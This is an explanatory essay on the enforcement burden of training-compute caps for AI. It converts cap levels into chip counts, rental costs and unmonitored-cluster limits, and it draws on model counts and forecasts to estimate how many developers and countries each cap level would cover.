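# How the burden of enforcing a training-compute cap grows as the cap is lowered

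## What a training-compute cap requires inspectors to know

A training-compute cap forbids training an artificial intelligence (AI) model with more than a stated number of computing operations. So far such caps exist only in draft international agreements, with limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. Lowering the cap may make some parts of enforcement far harder but not others, though people who compare the drafts commonly assume that a strict cap is far harder to enforce in general. Which parts get harder depends on what inspectors would need to find out, which in turn depends on what the cap counts.

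### Training runs and how to count them

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Software starts the parameters at more or less random values. It then feeds the model text or other data, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce that error, repeating these steps on thousands of chips for weeks or months. This process is called a training run. The first and usually the largest stage, pre-training, uses a broad range of data. Post-training then adapts the model, for instance by fine-tuning it on narrower material or by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Running the finished model for its users is called inference. A large part of the inspectors' problem is that the same chips can do all of these jobs.

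Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP that went into it, while speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, compares the total to the distance a car travels. Slow chips can reach any total given enough time, just as a slow car can cover any distance, so a limit on the total does not by itself determine which chips inspectors can ignore.

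For language models, engineers estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a fragment of text, somewhat shorter than a word. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, had 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which took roughly 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

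The main attraction of a compute cap is that a developer chooses both inputs to that formula before the run starts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that argues for halting the development of AI smarter than humans, published a draft agreement in 2025. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that the ideal limit would be on what models can do. But nobody knows what a model can do until after training, when any dangerous model already exists. A developer can calculate a run's total FLOP in advance, so it is unlikely to exceed a limit by accident.

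Compute also requires physical chips, which someone has to make, ship, house and power, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* adds that governments can withhold chips from those who break the rules, and that one company, Taiwan's TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones.

Training compute is only a loose guide to how dangerous a model is. A model's prediction error falls smoothly as training compute rises, a regularity called a scaling law, but its practical abilities improve less smoothly. While OpenAI was developing GPT-3, its early models scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Post-training can also improve a model greatly with little compute. *The role of compute thresholds* reports that many methods improve a model by as much as a fivefold increase in training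 compute would, and that some improve it by more than a twentyfold increase would. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took very little compute by the standards of language models, so a cap aimed at chatbots would miss a dangerous biology model of that size. Better methods also lower the compute needed for any given ability. These problems affect where a government should set the cap and how long that level stays useful, but an inspector's task at any level is still to establish how much compute was used.

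The total is harder to calculate than the formula suggests, because nobody has settled what counts towards it. Published estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run. The European Union's AI Act adds fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. California's law counts the original run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes, according to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the MIRI draft, defines a training run as any computation that optimises a model's parameters, including large experimental searches that update them. Chips calculate faster with shorter numbers, so the draft counts either the operations performed or their equivalent in 16-bit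 arithmetic, whichever is higher. A developer therefore gains nothing by switching to 8-bit.

The definitions are this wide because, if only the latest run counted, a developer could stop just short of the cap, save the model, and resume training the next month under a new name. An inspector who has watched a cluster for a month therefore still needs to know where the model came from and how much training it had already received.

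### Reporting thresholds and caps

Compute thresholds already exist in law, but not as caps on training. In California, a developer who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a transparency report and tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are at risk. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Large developers who fail in these duties can be fined up to $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The threshold triggers these duties but does not prohibit training above it.

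Suppose a company owns enough chips to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in a few months but uses all of them to serve a chatbot that someone else trained. California's rule requires nothing of it, and no official needs to look at its machines. The company would also comply with an international cap of 10^26 FLOP, but the other countries in the agreement could not know that without checking, because the same chips could have trained a forbidden model. A cap therefore burdens everyone who could exceed it, since inspectors must show that they did not, while a reporting threshold burdens only those who cross it.

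*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) bases its whole account of treaty enforcement on the principle that computing capacity must be under control wherever there is enough of it to break an agreement. On this account, even a cap that nobody violates requires a full inspectorate, which may have to carry out a very large number of inspections.

A developer can hide a training run from California too, so in principle the state also has to prove that no unreported run exists. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that none of the existing laws comes with an independent technical way to check that a developer has reported its compute accurately or disclosed every relevant run. The laws can rely instead on fines, whistleblowers and the fact that a company that spends a fortune on training a model generally wants to sell it. If a developer fails to report a run,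 the state loses some information, but an undetected breach of a cap might defeat the purpose of the treaty.

A single government could enforce a cap the way police enforce a speed limit, by punishing the offenders it happens to catch. That would be much cheaper, but it would not satisfy a rival. Scher and colleagues expect China and the United States each to assume that the other is hiding chips, and neither would limit its own training for long just because the other was prosecuting offenders at home. The burden of a cap therefore depends on how much proof the parties demand as well as on its level, and states that distrust one another demand a lot. Verification means gathering that proof. Enforcement in the narrower sense means stopping, punishing or deterring a breach, and it can start only once somebody has the evidence.

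### The levels on one scale

California's law has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's counterpart, the RAISE Act, uses the same 10^26 definition and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Illinois has enacted a similar law, which *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank AEI, compares with the other two. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes California's approach as trusting developers to manage their own risks and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. In November 2026 California published recommendations, not yet adopted, for going further with safety standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

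The European threshold is ten times lower. Under the AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries "systemic risk", and its provider must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or more than 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequences, but President Trump revoked the order on taking office.

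The proposed caps vary more widely. Among the drafts that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre, would both ban training above 10^27 and require a licence from 10^25. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, would ban training above 10^25. The MIRI draft is the strictest of the four. It would ban training above 10^24 and further training of existing models above 10^23. From 10^22 up to those limits, developers would need advance approval and would work under oversight. The draft would also forbid clusters of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside inspected facilities.

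| Training compute | Laws | Proposed agreements | Models somewhat above this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | – | Ban in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* | Possibly the largest runs of 2026 |
| 10^26 FLOP | Reporting duties in California, and in New York from 2027 | – | The largest runs of 2025 |
| 10^25 FLOP | Systemic-risk duties in the EU | Ban in *Toward a Global Regime*; licences in the two drafts with a 10^27 ban | GPT-4, Llama 3.1 405B |
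| 10^24 FLOP | – | Ban in the MIRI draft | DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120B |
| 10^23 FLOP | – | MIRI's ban on further training of existing models | GPT-3 |
| 10^22 FLOP | – | Start of MIRI's monitored band | – |

The top of the last column is uncertain because leading developers rarely publish their training compute. *The role of compute thresholds* puts GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about a fifth of 10^26, and records no known model above 10^26 at the time of writing. Outside estimates now put the largest runs of 2025 at several times 10^26. The article also reports that the compute used to train leading models grew by a factor of four to five a year between 2010 and May 2024. Starting from GPT-4, that pace would give 3 to 5 × 10^26 in early 2025, consistent with the outside estimates, and 2 to 6 × 10^27 by the autumn of 2026. The 2026 figure is an extrapolation,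 and growth may well have slowed. But if it is even roughly right, the loosest cap in the table would no longer be safely above the compute companies already use.

The open models that MIRI uses for comparison are far below that. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on it, took about 4 × 10^24, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. All three exceed MIRI's limit of 10^24. MIRI estimates that a run at that limit would cost around a million dollars, so the draft would cover organisations much smaller than the companies California is targeting. The separate limit of 10^23 exists because many models from before the agreement would already exceed 10^24, and developers have publicly released the parameters of many of them. A treaty could not now stop people from using those models, but it might stop them from making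 large changes to them.

MIRI wants to prevent superintelligence, by which it means AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, and it doesn't believe anyone knows how much compute such an AI would take. It therefore set the ban low, below the compute used to train models it regards as not yet dangerous in that sense, to leave a margin for better algorithms. It calls the levels its "current best guess", and the draft lets the treaty body change them. MIRI also considered how easily inspectors could monitor each level, which favours higher caps, but gave this little weight. Someone who thinks the danger is smaller or further off would choose a different number, but would face the same kind of inspection problem at any level.

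Earlier treaties have set limits of this sort. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 held American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set limits below what its parties already had, and they scrapped dozens of large warships to comply. Training runs are harder to verify than scrapped battleships, which are easy to count, because a run leaves behind a file and the chips that produced it are free for other work the next day.

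### What the burden consists of

"Burden" can mean three things here, and they do not necessarily grow together as the cap is lowered. The first is the number of actors inspectors must know about, whether or not those actors have any interest in breaking the rule. They include developers who could carry out a training run above the cap and owners of hardware on which someone else could. The second is the number of sites and chips. A single company may spread its hardware over many buildings, and inspectors must find each building before they can learn what happens inside. The third is the depth of inspection, meaning how much inspectors must learn about the work on each chip and how much of the owner's confidential data and code they must see to learn it.

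Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as the threshold falls, the search for undeclared hardware will become unworkable first, because a small facility looks like any other building. They think monitoring declared hardware should remain feasible because inspectors check each chip individually, although the cost rises with the number of actors. If they are right, a single difficulty figure for each level of the cap would hide the fact that one task becomes more expensive while the other becomes impossible.

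The depth of inspection depends at least as much on what a treaty still permits as on the level of the cap. Inspectors could confirm that a data centre is switched off with little more than a power meter. If its owner may run old models but not train new ones, inspectors have to distinguish inference from training on chips that do both. If the owner may train up to 10^24 FLOP with approval, as under the MIRI draft, they have to read the training code.

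## Working out how much hardware a cap corresponds to

Inspectors can see buildings and machines but not operations, so a treaty designer first has to convert the cap into a number of chips:

chips needed = cap in FLOP ÷ (effective FLOP/s per chip × seconds of training)

The usual yardstick is the H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia launched in 2022. Its top speed is 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit numbers. Training runs achieve only a fraction of the top speed, called utilisation, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other. At 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation, an H100 delivers about 10^15 FLOP/s. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, it performs about 8.5 × 10^21 operations, so a run of 10^24 FLOP takes 117 chips.

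| Training-compute cap | H100s for a 100-day run | Rental cost, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 117,000 | $770–990 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 11,700 | $77–99 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1,170 | $7.7–9.9 million |
| 10^24 FLOP | 117 | $770,000–990,000 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 12 | $77,000–99,000 |
| 10^22 FLOP | About one | $7,700–9,900 |

The cost column uses two hourly prices per chip, $2.74 for completed rentals and $3.53 for the median advertised rate, both from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At 10^24 FLOP, both prices give roughly MIRI's estimate of a million dollars.

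These prices will go out of date, but recent swings have been by a factor of about two, while each row of the table differs from the next by a factor of ten. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* puts one-year contracts at $2.70 to $3.40 an hour in early 2023, $1.45 to $1.95 in October 2025 and $2.10 to $2.70 in April 2026. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors in November 2026 that customers renewing multi-year rentals of chips from the H100's generation had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate.

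### Precision, utilisation and time

Scher and colleagues also assume 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation, which they call "realistic but optimistic". If a developer instead trains in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, each chip delivers only about 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, and every number in the table grows by a factor of 2.5, including the cost. A run of 10^26 FLOP then takes 29,300 chips, one of 10^24 takes 293, and one of 10^22 takes three.

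The slower figure seems closer to what developers have achieved. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 largely in 8-bit arithmetic and reported using about 2.7 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections. A run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP would take about 840,000 chip-hours under the optimistic assumptions and about 2.1 million under the slower ones.

A treaty designer should probably still use the optimistic figure, because the aim is to bound what a skilled cheat could do. Even that figure may turn out too low, because newer chips can calculate even faster with 4-bit numbers. The MIRI draft counts each operation at least once, however short the numbers are. If developers learn to train well at 4-bit precision, a chip that doubles its speed by switching from 8-bit would therefore reach any cap in half the time.

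A longer run needs fewer chips, but the rental bill stays the same because half as many chips are rented for twice as long. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes 39,000 H100s to finish in a month, 11,700 in 100 days and 3,200 in a year. Converting a cap into a cluster size therefore requires deciding how long a run that breaches the cap would have to take before it stopped being a worry.

### The largest cluster that can go unmonitored

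Inspectors cannot watch every chip in the world. A treaty therefore needs an unmonitored-cluster limit, meaning the largest cluster that may exist outside inspected facilities. The formula is the same as before, with the shortest acceptable breach in place of the length of the run:

unmonitored-cluster limit = cap in FLOP ÷ (effective FLOP/s per chip × shortest time a breach may take)

Suppose clusters must be small enough that breaching the cap would take at least two years. An H100 performs about 6.2 × 10^22 operations in that time, so the largest permitted cluster is about 1,600 H100-equivalents for a cap of 10^26, 160 for 10^25, 16 for 10^24 and fewer than two for 10^23. The permitted size is proportional to the cap. If lowering the cap tenfold raises the burden of enforcement more than tenfold, the cause must be something else, such as how many clusters of each size exist.

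The two-year figure is a guess about how long a hidden cluster could run before it was detected. MIRI argues that a 730-day run would be unprecedentedly long and might be discovered before it finished. The limit for a cap of 10^24 could rise to 64 chips if inspectors could count on finding a hidden cluster within six months, but it would have to fall to eight if they needed four years.

Training more slowly on fewer chips also costs less for a developer who wants to hide, because that developer probably has to buy chips and keep them somewhere private. Scher and colleagues estimated that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, the 117 chips needed for a secret 100-day run at 10^24 FLOP would cost about $3.7 million, while a developer willing to wait two years would need only the 16 chips.

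Other drafts imply very different waiting times. Koopmanschap and Barten list the computing speed above which each draft would require a cluster to be licensed or monitored. *A Narrow Path* sets this speed at 10^17 FLOP/s and *Keep the Future Human* at 10^18, or roughly 100 and 1,000 H100s by their 16-bit speed. With the optimistic assumptions, the largest cluster that needs no licence would take about three years to reach 10^25 FLOP, the licensing level for training runs, under *A Narrow Path*, but less than four months under *Keep the Future Human*. Neither cluster could reach the ban at 10^27 FLOP in under thirty years, so these limits mainly protect the licensing system.

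The MIRI draft applies its two-year figure inconsistently. Sixteen H100s need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but only 73 days to reach 10^23, the draft's limit on further training of existing models. Applying the two-year rule to that limit would mean allowing fewer than two chips. The same 16 chips reach 10^22, the bottom of the monitored band, in about a week, and Scher and colleagues accept that people could do this on undeclared hardware.

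MIRI chose 16 chips partly for practical reasons. Individuals rarely own $500,000 worth of chips, and nobody would exceed the limit by accident with a few old games consoles. MIRI also thinks a lower limit would make it harder to bring all the clusters above it into inspected facilities, and it concedes that inspectors probably could not reliably monitor even clusters of 16. It thinks that whatever people could train on 16 chips in a realistic time probably poses minimal risk, as long as the treaty also restricts research into better methods. The treaty body could lower the limit later, for example to eight.

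The limit depends on what counts as one cluster. The draft counts chips together if they are in the same place, if they are in separate machines whose links carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work together over a network. Internet connections outside data centres are generally slower than that, so ordinary household connections would not by themselves make neighbours' computers a cluster. Two servers with eight H100s each are exactly at the limit, and adding a third in the same building brings all three into scope. A 2026 revision also limits the chips' total memory to 1,280 gigabytes.

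The draft also compares different kinds of chip by multiplying each chip's top speed by the length, in bits, of the numbers it processes. A chip therefore gets no higher score for running twice as fast on numbers half as long. An H100 scores 15,824, and a chip with half that score counts as half an H100.

### Where ordinary computers come into scope

Gaming cards do the same kind of arithmetic as data-centre chips. Nvidia's RTX 5090, the top gaming card in its 2025 range, is roughly a fifth to two-fifths as fast as an H100. The lower figure is more realistic for training, because the card slows down when it adds up results as precisely as training normally requires. The higher figure is based on the card's top speed, which the MIRI draft counts.

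Desktop AI machines vary more. The GB10, the chip in Nvidia's small DGX Spark computer, is about an eighth as fast as an H100. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a card for professional workstations, is about half as fast, so a machine with four of them is equivalent to about two H100s. These are rough conversions based on top speeds, and actual training would probably be slower.

| Training-compute cap | Unmonitored limit (two-year rule), in H100-equivalents | Examples of what would exceed it |
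|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 16,000 | A very large data centre |
| 10^26 FLOP | 1,600 | Just over 200 servers with eight H100s each |
| 10^25 FLOP | 160 | 21 such servers |
| 10^24 FLOP | 16 | Three such servers, or 40 to 80 gaming cards |
| 10^23 FLOP | 1.6 | A workstation with four professional cards, or a rack of four to eight gaming cards |
| 10^22 FLOP | 0.16 | One gaming card |

A university laboratory therefore comes into scope at a cap of 10^24 if it owns three eight-chip servers. At 10^25 it would need 21, which is more typical of a computing centre than of a single research group. A hobbyist's rack and a single well-equipped workstation both come into scope at 10^23. An ordinary gaming computer comes into scope at 10^22, though it would have to run continuously for roughly ten to nineteen months to complete a forbidden run. A single DGX Spark would fall just outside the scope at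 that cap, since it would need about two and a half years.

As the cap falls from 10^24 to 10^22, the hardware needed to reach it changes from equipment that organisations buy to equipment that people have at home. MIRI avoids most of this problem by making 10^22 only the start of its monitored band, and it considers that level high enough that hobbyists will not cross it by accident. A treaty that banned training outright at 10^22 would have to cover individual gaming cards to rule out slow, deliberate breaches.

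### Memory and connections between chips

These machines can do less than their speed alone suggests, because memory also limits the size of the model they can train. During training, the chips must store every parameter, the latest correction to it and some running averages that determine the size of the next correction. With standard methods this takes around 16 bytes per parameter. An RTX 5090 has 32 GB, enough for about two billion parameters, while an H100 has 80 GB, enough for five billion.

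Developers commonly reckon that a fixed amount of compute produces the best model when it is trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. At 10^22 FLOP, that means a model of about nine billion parameters, which needs nearly 150 GB of memory to train. A gaming card has too little memory for this, as do a GB10 (119 GB) and a single RTX PRO 6000 (96 GB), according to the sizes listed in overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices*. At 10^23 FLOP, the best model would need about 460 GB, more than eight gaming cards or a four-card workstation can hold. Akamai's price list for rented machines, *Preisgestaltung für Cloud GPU*, includes a server with eight RTX PRO 6000 cards and a total of 768 GB, which would be enough.

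A shortage of memory does not prevent a breach, however, because the cap applies to the number of operations, whatever the quality of the model. Someone with one gaming card could reach 10^22 FLOP by training a model of two billion parameters on about 830 billion tokens, though the model would be worse than a larger one trained with the same compute. Developers can also save memory on the card by storing some values in fewer bits or by moving them into the computer's ordinary memory, though this second method slows training.

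When several machines train a model together, their speed also depends on the connections between them. In the simplest arrangement, each machine trains its own copy of the model on different data, and the machines average their corrections after every step. For a model of nine billion parameters, each machine has to send about 18 GB per step if it uses 16-bit numbers. The links inside an eight-chip H100 server can move that much in a fraction of a second. The eight-card server that Akamai rents out can send 16 gigabits a second over its network, so the same transfer takes about nine seconds. Over a home connection of one gigabit a second, it takes nearly two and a half minutes, and if each step needs ten seconds of calculation, the chips are idle more than 90% of the time. Hobbyists who pooled their gaming cards this way would therefore train far more slowly than their combined H100-equivalents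 suggest, unless they used methods that exchange corrections less often.

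## Counting the developers and training runs at each level

Chip counts show how large a forbidden training run would have to be, but not how many organisations are likely to attempt one. The best available guide to that is how many models developers have already trained at each level of compute. Most of the published figures come from Epoch AI, a research group whose public database covers more than 3,600 models and includes compute estimates for many of them.

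### Known models at each level

| Training compute | Known models above this level, mid-2025 | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | – |
| 10^25 FLOP | 33 | About 16-fold |
| 10^24 FLOP | 50 to 100 | 1.5- to 3-fold |
| 10^23 FLOP | At least 324 | 3- to 6-fold |

The figure for 10^23 comes from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) and the one for 10^24 from Scher and colleagues. The top two rows come from Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25. Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model known to exceed 10^26, at about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 may not belong in the top row, since Epoch AI estimates that its training used between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

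Between 10^25 and 10^23 FLOP, each tenfold cut in the cap multiplied the number of models above it by only about three, whereas proportional growth would have multiplied it by ten. The increase from 10^26 to 10^25 was much steeper because the largest runs had only just passed 10^26.

The same thing happened one level down two years earlier. Kumar and Manning (2025) report in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that by the end of 2023, 4 notable models exceeded 10^25, 19 exceeded 10^24 and 54 exceeded 10^23. ("Notable" is Epoch AI's label for models that were state of the art, highly cited, widely used, expensive to train or historically important.) Their median forecast for the end of 2026 is 24 models above 10^26 and 77 above 10^25. A treaty designer choosing between those two caps today can therefore expect about three times as many models above the lower cap, not 16 times as many.

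Kumar and Manning's analysis of how developers divide their compute suggests why the multiplier is so small. Between 2017 and 2023, models of any given size received about ten times as much compute in total as models a tenth of that size. In 2023, for example, about 90% of the compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, and about 9% to models in the next tenfold band down. But each model in the upper band also needed about ten times as much compute, so the two bands contained similar numbers of models. In general:

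models in a band ÷ models in the band above it = 10^(1 − k)

where the upper band receives 10^k times as much compute as the lower one. Kumar and Manning use values of k between 0.9 and 1.1, which means that each band contains 0.8 to 1.3 times as many models as the band above it. Within a single year, lowering a threshold tenfold therefore adds a roughly constant number of models. In 2023, 5 notable models were within a factor of about 3 of the largest, 11 were within a factor of 10, and 17 were within a factor of about 30. Totals that build up over several years rise faster than this, because the largest models of earlier years now sit in the lower bands.

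### Why the low end is undercounted

This pattern may partly reflect which models get into the database. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* requires reliable documentation for each model. The largest models nearly always qualify, because companies want to sell them, but many smaller ones have little documentation. Kumar and Manning suggest allowing for this by choosing a lower k. With k at 0.5, each band would contain about three times as many models as the band above it.

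Of the 324 known models above 10^23 FLOP, 156 count as notable, and only 84 of those have a specific compute estimate. Epoch AI uses this last group for its forecasts, and it warns that the forecasts could be too low by a factor of four or more at compute levels a hundred to a thousand times below the largest runs. That factor accounts only for known models left out of the forecasts. Training runs that Epoch AI doesn't know about add to the undercount, and nobody has measured how many there are.

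Rahman, Owen and You (2024), in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, describe how Epoch AI looks for models above 10^23. They went through the leaderboards of standard tests and the models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share their work, and searched the web in 15 languages besides English. By the end of March 2024 they had confirmed 81 models and found 86 more that might exceed 10^23, but whose developers had not published enough to tell. Searches in Chinese turned up many models they had not known about. They expect to have missed models inside commercial products, such as cybersecurity software, and any that laboratories kept secret.

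A cap also applies to training runs, and one published model can involve many of them. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as a single model because R1 is a post-trained version of V3, but an inspector would have to check both. Developers also run experiments and abandon runs that go badly, and they rarely publish either. Kumar and Manning assume that only 40% of AI compute in 2025 and 2026 goes into training models that developers release, and that the rest goes to inference, experiments and other work.

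The multiplier of about three therefore holds for published models but may not hold for training runs. If the 33 models above 10^25 were the only runs at that level, a multiplier of ten for each tenfold cut in the cap would require 3,300 runs above 10^23, about 3,000 of them unrecorded. A run at 10^23 cost hundreds of thousands of dollars at late-2023 prices, according to Rahman and colleagues. Many organisations could afford that, so 3,000 unrecorded runs are conceivable, particularly if large developers' experiments count as runs.

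The counts are rough even for the models trained with the most compute. Of the 33 models above 10^25, Epoch AI rates its compute estimate as high-precision for nine and as speculative for ten. Epoch often infers a model's compute from test scores, and when it tried this method on models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It also lists another 22 models that are probably below 10^25 but might not be. Inspectors with access to developers' records could settle most of these cases, but governments have to choose a cap before inspectors have that access.

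### Forecasts of the number of models

Both groups also estimate how fast the totals will grow. Epoch AI starts by projecting the compute of each year's largest training run from spending on the cluster, computing speed per dollar and the length of the run. In the median scenario, spending grows about threefold a year and speed per dollar about 1.3-fold, while the length of the run starts at 100 days and grows by about 13% a year. Together these roughly continue the historical trend, in which the largest run's compute has grown 4.6-fold a year.

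Epoch AI then projects how many notable models developers will publish each year and spreads them over different sizes using the distribution from 2010 to 2024, with size measured relative to the largest run. It adjusts the top end of the distribution to match an assumption about how many developers will keep up with the leader. Finally, it draws models at random from the distribution and counts those above each threshold.

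| | Conservative scenario | Median scenario | Aggressive scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models published in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of these, within a factor of ten of the largest | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| All notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
| All notable models above 10^26 by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

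The aggressive scenario would need about 700 gigawatts of power for training alone in 2030. Epoch AI expects all AI data centres together to have around 100 gigawatts by then, so 528 is best read as an extreme figure.

Kumar and Manning work in the opposite direction, from the total compute AI uses worldwide. They project that this total will grow about 4.1-fold a year, and assign 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divide the training compute among models of different sizes, using the pattern from 2017 to 2023. The largest run takes between 5% and 50% of each year's training compute. If its share is low, many developers can train models close to the largest size, which raises the forecast.

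| Training compute | Models above this level, end of 2026 | Models above this level, end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 2 (0 to 5) | 27 (9 to 56) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 24 (12 to 38) | 81 (45 to 148) |
| 10^25 FLOP | 77 (51 to 119) | 165 (103 to 306) |

The main figures are medians, and the ranges in brackets are 90% intervals. Lowering a threshold from 10^27 to 10^26 would triple the number of models above it by the end of 2028, and lowering it again to 10^25 would only double that number.

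The two forecasts nearly agree for the start of 2027, at about 30 and 24 models above 10^26. Both extrapolate from the same database, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. They diverge later. Epoch AI expects 80 models by 2028, while Kumar and Manning's median doesn't reach 80 until the end of that year.

Kumar and Manning also tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within their 90% intervals. But the data they had used to fit the method included those years, and some of the intervals were very wide. For models above 10^23 in 2023, the interval ran from 36 to 128, and the actual count was 54.

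Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 can only partly test Kumar and Manning's forecasts for the end of 2025, because as of November 2026 it still contained nothing newer than mid-2025. The 33 models on the list fit their interval of 32 to 64. The two above 10^26 fell short of their interval of 3 to 11, but developers had another half a year to release more.

Chip sales provide an indirect check on the figures for 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Kumar and Manning assumed that AI compute grows 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of the 6.3-fold historical trend in training compute and a more cautious forecast of 3.4-fold. The cautious forecast assumes that the stock of suitable chips grows 2.25-fold a year and the share of them working on AI grows 1.5-fold. If the stock grows 2.5-fold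 instead, AI compute grows about 3.75-fold, slightly less than they assumed. The hardware trend therefore suggests a few models fewer than their medians, provided developers still devote the same share of their compute to training. The compute used in the largest known run, at least, was still growing exponentially in August 2026, according to a chart that the writer Dror Poleg maintains from Epoch AI's data.

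### Thresholds that move with the largest run

On either forecast, a fixed reporting threshold covers more models every year. Kumar and Manning therefore also examine a threshold that rises with the largest training run. For example, a regulator could look up the largest run so far every three months and cover all new models trained with at least a tenth of its compute. Their median forecast is that this rule would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, though the 90% intervals run from 6 to 35. The medians are 6 to 8 a year for a threshold at about a third of the largest run, and 20 to 24 for one at about a thirtieth. Past counts varied more than these medians do. There were 7 notable models within a factor of ten of the largest in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023.

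A threshold that rises with the largest training run suits a reporting law because it gives the regulator a predictable workload. It could not serve as a cap, because it would not restrict developers for long. It could set the lower limit of the range monitored below a cap, but it would stop rising once the cap kept the largest permitted run from growing.

The figure of about 15 models a year would not apply to such a band either. Few developers come close to the largest run today because it costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A run just under 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars, so many more organisations could afford to train up to the limit.

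### From models to developers

The 33 models above 10^25 came from 12 developers in four countries. Seven were American (Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI), three were Chinese (ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu), and the other two were Mistral in France and Aramco in Saudi Arabia. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together trained 19 of the 33. The only developers listed above 10^26 are xAI and possibly Anthropic, both American.

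Many more developers have trained models at 10^23. The 81 models that Rahman and colleagues had confirmed by March 2024 came from 18 countries, with 43 from American organisations and 19 from Chinese ones. Companies working without a university or government partner trained 71 of the 81. Rahman and colleagues do not give the total number of developers. Developers above 10^25 trained nearly three models each on average. At the same rate, the 324 models at 10^23 as of mid-2025 would have come from about 120 organisations. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, since Google and Meta each trained many models of this size while other developers may have trained only one.

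The number of countries may matter more to a treaty than the number of companies. At a cap of 10^25 FLOP, four governments could together have inspected every known developer, but at 10^23 FLOP, at least 18 would have had to inspect developers themselves or admit outside inspectors.

For the EU's threshold of 10^25, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* estimates that the systemic-risk rules apply to 5 to 15 companies worldwide. The website is not an official body, but its range is consistent with the 12 developers on Epoch AI's list. The two groups may differ, though, because Kumar and Manning note that the EU's rules do not reach models available only in other places, such as China, and may not cover video generators. The rules could also apply to companies that modify someone else's model. According to the text of the Act on artificialintelligenceact.eu,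 the European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its developer has not reported it.

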